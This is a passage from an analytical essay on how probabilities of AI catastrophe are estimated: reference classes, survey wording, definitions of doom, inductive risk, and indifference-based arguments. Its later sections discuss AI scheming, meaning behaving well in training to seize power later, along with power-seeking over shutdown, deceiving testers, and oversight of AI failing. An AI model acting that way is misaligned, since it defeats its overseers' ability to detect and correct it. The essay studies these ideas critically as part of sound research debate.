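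An arithmetic mean is appropriate when the figures come from rival hypotheses, one of which may be right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% credence to the view that AI will treat people as early humans treated large animals, and thinks extinction has a 50% chance if so. That view adds 5 percentage points to the forecaster's overall estimate of extinction risk, however small the risk is on every other view. Davidson combined models in this way, giving each an initial weight and then shifting weight away from those that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability.

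The geometric mean makes more sense when the figures are noisy measurements of one quantity, each as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. If new evidence multiplies all the odds by 3, it also multiplies their geometric mean by 3, so the forecaster gets the same result whether they average before or after updating.

The arithmetic mean suits the species class better, because dividing by 1, 8 or 450 reflects different views about which animals AI resembles, not different measurements of the same thing. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low figures. Adding a fourth figure of one in a billion to the three above lowers it from 4.0% to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 18.8% to 14.1%. A figure of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest value before calculating it.

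Choosing the arithmetic mean doesn't make 6.69% a precise prior. For that, the weights would have to be real credences that each comparison is the right one, and Freitas-Groff set them partly by intuition. The detailed part of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* also gives different figures, 8.24% and 0.907%, for what appear to be the same two averages.

### The reference class problem

AI has so far been classified as a threatening invention, a product and a more capable species, and each classification gives a different probability of extinction. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In Hájek's version (*The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007), the problem arises when someone wants the probability of a proposition that can be classified in several ways, and the probability changes with the classification.

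Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, although many philosophers think it affects only frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in some class. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how someone divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so someone must specify the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and any actual event belongs to many set-ups at once.

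Subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, face the reference class problem if they hold that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, because they then have to specify which ones. Without any such further requirement they escape the problem, but they permit a credence of 0.001% and a credence of 90% alike. Hájek calls accounts of this sort "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why probability should guide what anyone does. His claim that every interpretation faces the problem therefore applies only to the versions that offer guidance, which are the ones a forecaster needs.

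The problem is familiar in medicine. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk from people who share the patient's age, disease or test results. In *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, Devanesan (2023) argues that redescribing such estimates as credences about one patient doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor must still decide which facts should constrain the credence.

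The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. This often works tolerably well for medical patients. For AI, the narrow classes, such as machines that outplan all humans, are empty, and the wide ones have statistics because they include asteroids and cars. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how much relevance to give up for more data.

Hájek himself responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of extinction given a threatening invention and the probability of extinction given the arrival of a more capable species can then both be correct. This removes the paradox, but someone who has to act still needs to know which of the two probabilities to act on.

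### Whether AI extinction has any suitable class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no usable reference class exists for extinction caused by AI. They accept that no event has an obviously correct class, so AI extinction differs from other events only in degree. For coin tosses, the past is an excellent guide. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested that before 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

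Some argue that past events don't provide a useful base rate for human extinction from AI. In their view, the uncertainty is mostly about whether anybody will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and industrial revolutions, industrial accidents and the extinction of the mammoths provide no evidence about either.

They contrast AI risk with asteroid risk, which scientists can estimate even though no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some physics, help show how large an impact would darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse. Nobody has a comparable law for extrapolating from small AI accidents to large ones.

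Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters with good track records can fill the gap. They argue that skill at predicting elections need not carry over to an event so unlike them, and that a forecaster can have a good track record despite large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster is worse. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million danger at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

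Much of this is right, but "tell us nothing" goes too far. The extinction of large animals shows that a species can destroy others without intending to, and 81 safe inventions make it hard to believe that frightening technologies usually end in disaster. The argument also weakens the support for low estimates as much as for high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using such numbers to justify public policy, where they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But someone deciding what to believe can't treat the absence of a reference class as evidence that the risk is small.

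Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities are useful even when the reference class is poor. She gave the example of nuclear escalation, where the record consists of several close calls and a single war in which a country used nuclear weapons. Forecasters can still ask how much the risk would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. She also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 34% on December 15, 2021, and at 70% on February 11, while some news outlets were still publishing confident denials that Russia would invade.

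Hickman shows that a number can be informative when it changes, and that people who refuse to give one still rely on a hidden estimate. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vague one. But the Ukraine forecasters could draw on a long history of invasions and watch an army gather at the border, and they found out within weeks who was right. For AI, Hickman suggests checking whose expectations about nearer events come true, and so whether AI behaves more like search engines or nuclear weapons. This could gradually improve the choice of reference class, although correctly predicting what AI will be able to do is weak evidence that someone knows whether it would kill everyone.

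### Combining poor classes

Davidson thought that many weak arguments, each from a different reference class, could together constrain a prior. Freitas-Groff responds similarly to the complaint that reference classes lead only to "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks its favourite. Listing the classes at least shows what someone has to rely on to reach a given number. Among Freitas-Groff's extinction rates, only the loss of large animals to humans gives more than 50%, so anyone whose prior is that high must either rely on that episode or have reasons from outside the classes.

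Poor reference classes are most useful when forecasters know in which direction each one errs. Freitas-Groff expects the estimate from known threats to be too low and the estimate from past inventions to be too high, since the latter starts from 50% and ignores humanity's long survival. If both judgements are correct, the prior lies between 0.005% and 4%. But both depend on beliefs about what AI is like. Yudkowsky, for instance, would deny that a superintelligent system is a typical member of a class that includes gunpowder. On that view, the record of 81 safe inventions sets no upper limit on the prior.

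The lower limit is harder to dismiss. To get from 0.005% down to one in a billion, a sceptic has to hold that AI is about 50,000 times less likely to cause extinction than an average known threat, and it's difficult to think of evidence that would support so large a factor. Adding more reference classes wouldn't necessarily tighten either limit. If no past case includes an agent that can outplan humanity, every estimate may err in the same direction, and averaging them wouldn't remove that error.

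The remaining range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, excludes priors near zero and priors above one half, which many people on either side would not have conceded at the start. Most of the dispute is still open, because reaching 20% from the bottom of the range takes evidence about 2,000 times as strong as reaching it from the top.

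## How definitions, wording and values shape the number

Freitas-Groff's priors are all for human extinction, but Scribner notes that some people who give a p(doom) also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same future and report different numbers.

### Which events count as doom

The choice of event affects how much people disagree, as well as how worried they look. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports results from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore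 six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the wider event. When the question covered a wider set of AI disasters over 1,000 years, even groups with opposite views on AI gave similar answers.

Surveys also ask about permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Writers on existential risk often prefer a broader definition, the loss of humanity's potential. The table applies these definitions to four imagined futures.

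| Imagined future | Extinction | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | Permanent disempowerment | Loss of humanity's potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disease designed with AI kills 15% of people, and society recovers | No | Yes | No | No, if the recovery is complete |
| AI runs the world for ever and keeps people comfortable | No | No | Yes | Depends on how much self-government matters |
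| People have fewer and fewer children and die out over 300 years, while AI successors flourish | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on whether the successors' lives count |
| AI kills everyone within a year and creates nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone could fill in the first two columns by counting people. Disempowerment takes some judgement about how much control people must lose to count as disempowered. Only the last column requires a view of what is valuable.

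*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable" development. Intelligent AI successors would also originate on Earth, so human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe under this definition. It would depend on whether the successors' future was desirable. That may depend on whether they are conscious, and on whether human families and traditions have irreplaceable value.

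Estimates also depend on how good people think the future could have been. Someone who hopes humanity will settle other stars might call a comfortable civilisation that can never leave Earth an existential catastrophe, while someone with more modest hopes would call it a success.

Suppose two people both give 5% to the last future in the table and 15% to the one with flourishing successors. If the first counts the successors as a good outcome and the second doesn't, the first will report a 5% chance of existential catastrophe and the second 20%. They agree on how likely these futures are and differ only in how they value them, so no experiment on AI systems could reduce the fourfold gap.

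Forecasters can avoid this confusion by reporting a separate number for each event. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at nearly 50%, but the probability of an AI takeover at only about 20%. A reader who sees just one of those figures will misjudge how worried Christiano was about any particular event.

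### What Amodei's 25% referred to

At a public event on September 17, 2025, Axios head Jim VandeHei asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

News outlets reported this answer differently. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure in its headline to job losses and security risks. Windows Central's headline is the hardest to defend, because Amodei's warning in the same conversation that many white-collar jobs could disappear within five years was a separate forecast.

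Dario Amodei's other statements help a little. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". Later that year, in remarks reproduced by the newsletter Newcomer, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) turned the same range into a probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. The published summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), applies the range to "civilizational collapse".

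Amodei doesn't mention extinction or set a deadline in any of the quoted remarks. His 25% is best read as the top of his range for a civilisation-scale disaster, which might or might not kill everyone. Even that may be too precise, because his 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future that turns out moderately well. He was probably speaking loosely on a stage. If a third of the bad outcomes he had in mind were extinctions, his probability of extinction would be about 8%, but nothing he said supports a third over a tenth. His higher number therefore doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger, whose 10% is for the death of every human within ten years.

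### Whether a permanent loss has a probability

A loss is permanent if humanity never recovers from it. Nobody could confirm this by observation, because even after a million years without a recovery, one might begin the following year.

Some people go further and conclude that any precise probability of permanent loss is an illusion. To estimate that probability by simulation, a researcher needs a program that labels each simulated future as lost or not. The program has to stop reading each future at some point, so it will mislabel some in which a recovery comes later.

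But mathematicians routinely calculate probabilities for events that no finite record could confirm. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1, wins £1 with probability 0.6 or loses £1 with probability 0.4 in each round, and plays until the money runs out. Let *r* be the probability of ever going broke. The gambler either loses the first round, or wins it and later loses £1 twice over, so

$$r=0.4+0.6\,r^2$$

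The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because the game favours the gambler, the chance of going broke is 2/3, and the chance of never going broke is exactly 1/3. No number of rounds could show that a particular gambler will never go broke. A program that stopped after 1,000 rounds would mislabel a few gamblers, but this would barely change its estimate.

So the probability of a permanent loss isn't undefined. It can still be very hard to pin down, because it depends on assumptions about the distant future. Suppose civilisation has collapsed and has a 10% chance of recovering in the first century. If that chance stays at 10% in every later century, recovery is certain in the long run and the probability of permanent loss is zero. If the chance halves each century, the probability of permanent loss is

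$$\left(1-0.1\right)\left(1-0.05\right)\left(1-0.025\right)\cdots\approx 0.81$$

A thousand years without recovery after a collapse would favour the second assumption by only about 2.3 to 1. Forecasters estimating the probability today, before any collapse, have even less evidence.

Extinction mostly avoids this difficulty because it is clearly permanent. The difficulty is worst for collapse and disempowerment, where people survive and might regain what they lost. Forecasters who want an answerable question can replace "permanent" with a date and ask, for example, whether people will still be able to switch off the most capable AI systems in 2100. But the new question leaves out permanence, which is part of what made the original event so bad.

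### How the question changes the answer

How a question is asked can also change people's estimates. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

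That is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For comparison, the worried group's 20% for an AI catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

The lower number is hard to defend. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100. At 1 in 15 million, humans would be over a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, despite having nuclear weapons. The 5% is no more trustworthy, since people who think a risk is small may just write a small whole number. Most of these respondents probably had no settled credence and made up a number when asked.

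The follow-up also changed two things at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The examples may have anchored people to tiny probabilities, or the odds format may have made tiny probabilities easier to express.

In the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, giving a personal opinion, guessed that experts and superforecasters have less of this problem, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That sounds right, but the employee added that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities and that the institute had begun a project on them. In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought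 the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

The evidence about AI researchers is better. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the most recent round, from 2024. The round before that, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reached 2,778 researchers. It allows a clean comparison of wordings because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question.

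| What the 2023 question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction, or disempowerment that is just as permanent and severe | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome, because humans could not control advanced AI | 10% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than all of them combined. But different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Researchers tend to give round numbers, and if the median is near the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers, a slight difference between the groups can double it. Naming a cause may also have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

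The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. AI Impacts points out that the answers are consistent, since a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The exact match is still suspicious, because it means either that the typical researcher thinks the danger will be over within a century or that respondents paid little attention to the deadline.

All respondents also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to say that about half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk, or that little more than a third do.

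Still, the median moved by a factor of two, far less than a factor of 750,000. This suggests that wording alone doesn't explain the gap between well-informed sceptics and worriers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI Impacts changed the description of the event and never asked for "1 in X" odds.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) later asked AI systems the first of these questions, word for word. The 10% result is twice the researchers' median. It deserves little weight as a second opinion, because language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about this question.

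### Whether the cost of error belongs in a prior

Missing a real catastrophe would be far worse than raising a false alarm. Should that raise anyone's estimate?

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that values belong in science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis, they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

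Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave other people to decide what to do with it. If a batch of vaccine might go to either children or animals, no single standard of proof suits both uses, but the same probability can inform both decisions.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 2%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey's side has the stronger argument, at least where the probability is a degree of belief, because a person can be 2% confident of a disaster without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

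Jeffrey's separation also seems right for a rule such as "AI is safe until someone shows that it is dangerous". Two regulators might both give a new system a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but one allows its release unless a critic proves the danger, while the other forbids it until the developer proves that it is safe. This difference gives neither regulator a reason to revise the 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a rule of this kind when they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and someone could follow it with a credence of 0.1% or 10%.

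Letting the rule change the credence can push it too high or too low. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a delay that prevents it would cause a loss of 50. At 2%, the expected loss from the disaster is 20, so the delay isn't worthwhile. If a cautious analyst reports 10% because the disaster would be so terrible, the expected loss becomes 100 and the delay seems worthwhile. The analyst has counted the disaster's severity twice, once in the probability and again in the 1,000 units. A person who turns "safe until shown dangerous" into a credence of zero makes an even worse mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio remains zero, so no evidence could ever convince them of the danger.

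Heather Douglas accepts that values shouldn't serve as evidence, but doubts that scientists can keep them out of their work until the final decision. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discusses pathologists who examined slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the borderline cases as cancer risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the pathologists' results relies on that choice and may not know that it was made.

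People who test AI face similar borderline cases. When a model gives a false answer, somebody has to decide whether it deceived the tester or just made a mistake. Others can update on "the model deceived its testers" as evidence only after that decision.

Jeffrey had a partial answer to this as well. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he gave a rule for updating on evidence that is itself uncertain. If *D* is the claim that the model deceived its testers, and *q* is how confident a person becomes in *D* after reading the test results, their new credence in a catastrophe *C* is

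$$P_{\text{new}}(C)=q\,P(C\mid D)+(1-q)\,P(C\mid \text{not }D)$$

In the earlier invented example, in which testers catch a model deceiving them, a worried person's estimate rose from 20% to about 27%. If that person is only 80% sure that the model was deceiving anyone, the rule gives 23%. Testers can therefore report "80%" instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which would hide their view of whether a false alarm or a missed deception is worse.

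But nobody can do this for every choice. Testers also decide which tests to run, which results look too odd to trust and when they have checked enough, and they rarely attach a probability to any of these decisions. Constructing a prior is much the same. An analyst who dreads missing a catastrophe may keep the mammoths in the reference class and take the arithmetic mean, while one who dreads a false alarm may find reasons to drop the mammoths. Both may believe their choices are purely technical, but choices like these produced Freitas-Groff's whole range of priors.

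Jeffrey was right that a credence should not depend on which error would be worse, but Douglas was right that it is hard to produce one without making that judgment. A forecaster can at least publish the result under each defensible choice, so that readers who disagree about which error is worse can see how much that judgment affects the number.

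## Dividing probability evenly under ignorance

A forecaster who thinks no reference class fits AI can instead try giving every possibility the same probability. Under what philosophers call the principle of indifference, a person should give equal probability to possibilities that their evidence doesn't distinguish. For example, a detective who knows only that one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer would give each resident a 0.1% probability of being guilty.

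The principle appeals to people who have no data because it doesn't require any. It also looks fair, since giving one resident 5% for no reason would be arbitrary, and it gives the right answers for coins and dice.

Dividing probability evenly can give conflicting answers because people can usually list the possibilities in more than one way. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory wants the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre. Such a cube has a face of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so the probability is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the person spreads it evenly over side length, face area or volume.

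| Quantity given an even spread | Range | Value for a half-metre cube | Probability of a side of at most half a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and total ignorance about the factory gives no reason to prefer one row.

The same thing happens with AI forecasts. Laplace's rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years because it spreads credence evenly over the yearly chance of success. Spreading credence evenly over the ten-year chance instead gives 50%.

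### Four ways to survive

In 2025 the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
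- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity.

They look a few thousand years ahead. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices.

They treat the four stories as layers of protection, so destruction (*D*) requires all of them to fail. With T, C, A and O for the four stories in order,

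$$P(D)=P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C\mid\neg T)\,P(\neg A\mid\neg T,\neg C)\,P(\neg O\mid\neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

Even odds on each of the four layers give a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of all of them failing. This doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each 50% is the chance that a layer holds once the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each layer 50% without assuming anything about whether the others held would need to assume independence to get the same answer.

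But an indifferent person could also list five outcomes, the four stories and destruction, and give each 20%. Or they could list only survival and destruction, and give each 50%. Of the three resulting probabilities of destruction, the highest is eight times the lowest.

The calculation behind the 6.25% divides probability unevenly among the outcomes anyway. Technical plateau gets 50%, cultural plateau (a ban) 25%, alignment 12.5%, and oversight and destruction 6.25% each. Moving the ban to the front of the list would raise its probability to 50% without any new evidence about bans.

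The result also depends on whether the list contains ways to survive or ways to die. Suppose someone lists four ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones haven't. Humanity then survives only if none of them happens, so the probability of destruction is 93.75%. Carlsmith's six premises must all hold for catastrophe to occur, so giving each even odds would make its probability about 1.6%.

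Cappelen and colleagues don't base their case on indifference. They argue that each story faces a specific obstacle. AI has improved predictably with more computing power, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban requires rival governments and companies to give up large rewards. Powerful AI systems could compete with people for resources and control, whatever their final goals. And over thousands of years even a small yearly chance that oversight fails adds up. The 50% case is one of several illustrations:

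| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for any one layer differ only by a factor of nine. A forecaster who gives every layer somewhere between 5% and 25% ends up between 32% and 81%. (*AI Survival Stories* has 24% for the lower figure, which is an arithmetic slip.)

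They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined probability of 80% still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of destruction under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed. This is a useful check on claims that the risk is tiny. Whether 75% is too confident depends on how serious the obstacles are, so the 5% figure is only as reliable as the arguments about computing power, rivalry and the other obstacles.

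### Grossi's correction and the unknown stories

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that indifference should give a number above 6.25%. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and divides the 50% for oversight evenly between them. If alignment has already failed, only the second half is left. Oversight then has a 25% chance of success, and the probability of destruction becomes

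$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.75=9.375\%$$

Adding a ban on the research as a third kind of oversight leaves only a third of the 50% and raises the result to about 10.4%.

This is a fair warning to anyone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working without first assuming that alignment has failed. But Cappelen and colleagues already assume that failure when they give their 50%, so the correction doesn't obviously apply to them.

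Grossi's numbers are also inconsistent. On the assumptions in *What are the odds?*, oversight by AI succeeds if and only if alignment does, so once the plateaus have failed it must have the same 50% chance as alignment. Under the even split, the other kind of oversight is equally likely and the two never occur together, so it also has a 50% chance. One or the other would then always succeed, and the probability of destruction would be zero. Even if each split looks harmless, splitting evenly at two levels of detail can produce a contradiction.

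Grossi's point about survival stories that nobody has thought of is stronger. Adding one unknown story with even odds halves the 6.25% to 3.125%, and adding four such stories lowers it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for any number, or even for a range.

The philosopher Dung suggests a survival story that may have been missed, in which many superhuman AI systems exist, most with aims that people wouldn't want, and each might stop the others from taking over. Because a list of survival stories can always leave some out, Dung thinks estimating the risk from one gives an upper bound. A list of ways humanity could be destroyed can also leave some out, so it gives a lower bound, and forecasters should use both.

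In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They doubt that the missing stories matter much. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness or a better party, and such a list works well in practice.

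This works for parties because people have been to a lot of them. Nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, so it's hard to know how complete the list is. Dung's bounds are still a good idea, provided the probabilities that go into them are real estimates. Assigning even odds instead gave a "lower bound" of 93.75% from four ways to be destroyed and an "upper bound" of 6.25% from four ways to survive.

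### Counting the goals an AI might have

A second way to divide probability evenly is over the goals a trained AI might have. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes an argument, often called the counting argument, about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, since behaving well for now would help it pursue that goal later. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Among the systems that score well in training, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

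*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalizes the usually informal idea that most goals would make an AI seek power. It represents a goal as a function that assigns a value to every outcome, and draws that function at random from a distribution that stays the same if any outcomes swap places. This applies the principle of indifference to goals, because no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the AI wants most.

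In a toy version of such an argument, an AI can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose from three others. If its ranking of the four is random, its favourite is among those three with probability 3/4, so most random goals favour staying on. But this probability depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Describing the same three outcomes in more detail, so that they count as thirty, raises it to 30/31, or about 97%.

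An AI also might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that defenders of the argument often show only that power would help with many goals, and then assume that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but many of them don't spend their lives getting as much of it as they can.

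Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge the counting itself with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. A neural network overfits if it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both. By the same counting reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

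In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

The share of these that also get most other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet trained networks do learn to add, even though bad networks can be built. Researchers who deliberately trained for failure found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

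These results show that training is nothing like a random draw from all the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is false. They add that even its defenders would have to restrict it. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, would apply it only to the quantity that explains the others. If the cube factory's machine sets the length of a side, and the area and volume follow from that, he would spread probability evenly over length. Belrose and Pope think this restriction would rule out applying the principle to goals, because an AI's behaviour comes first and its "goal" is a description people give of it afterwards.

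Several readers replied that the overfitting example relies on counting the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, and simple functions correspond to many more settings of those numbers than complicated ones do. Someone who counts settings instead of functions would therefore expect networks to learn to add. Counting settings avoids the problem in the overfitting example, but it makes the argument much less useful as a shortcut. Knowing whether most settings lead to scheming requires knowing a lot about how training works, and someone who knows that is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

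Success at addition is also weak evidence about scheming. As Carlsmith points out, a schemer would do well on new test problems too, since doing well is part of its plan. Readers of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discussed an experiment that bears more directly on goals. A system playing a simple video game was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran to the right anyway, so it had picked up the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training rounds fixed this. Simply counting the possible wrong goals would not have led us to expect that so little varied training would be enough. But the system was far too limited to scheme, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI that could.

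Carlsmith mostly relies on a weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument. On this version, many different goals seem to lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them, but no probabilities are assigned by counting. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food, but learning that he loves Mexican food would quickly outweigh the count. Carlsmith says the same about evidence on what training favours.

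The comparison makes the hazy version look stronger than it is. Restaurants stay open because people eat in them, so a thousand Chinese restaurants in a city are evidence about what people there like. The number of goals someone can think of has no such connection to what training produces. Still, the hazy argument is enough to make it unreasonable to ignore scheming without examining how training works.

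It is also hard to see how Belrose and Pope reach their own estimate of "perhaps 0.1% or less" for the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't give a reason to rule it out. They do mention some evidence against scheming, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. But they discuss this evidence very briefly, and it would have to be strong to justify 0.1%.

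*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position. It compares a count of goals to a map that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, because describing a complicated system by its "goal" can distort how common each kind of system is. One reader objected that almost any reasonable way of describing the possibilities makes friendly goals a tiny fraction. The reply was that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the sets of DNA that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs again and again because they were useful. The outcome depends on whether training favours concern for people as strongly as evolution favoured legs, which cannot be determined by counting.

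### Whether this is the decisive time

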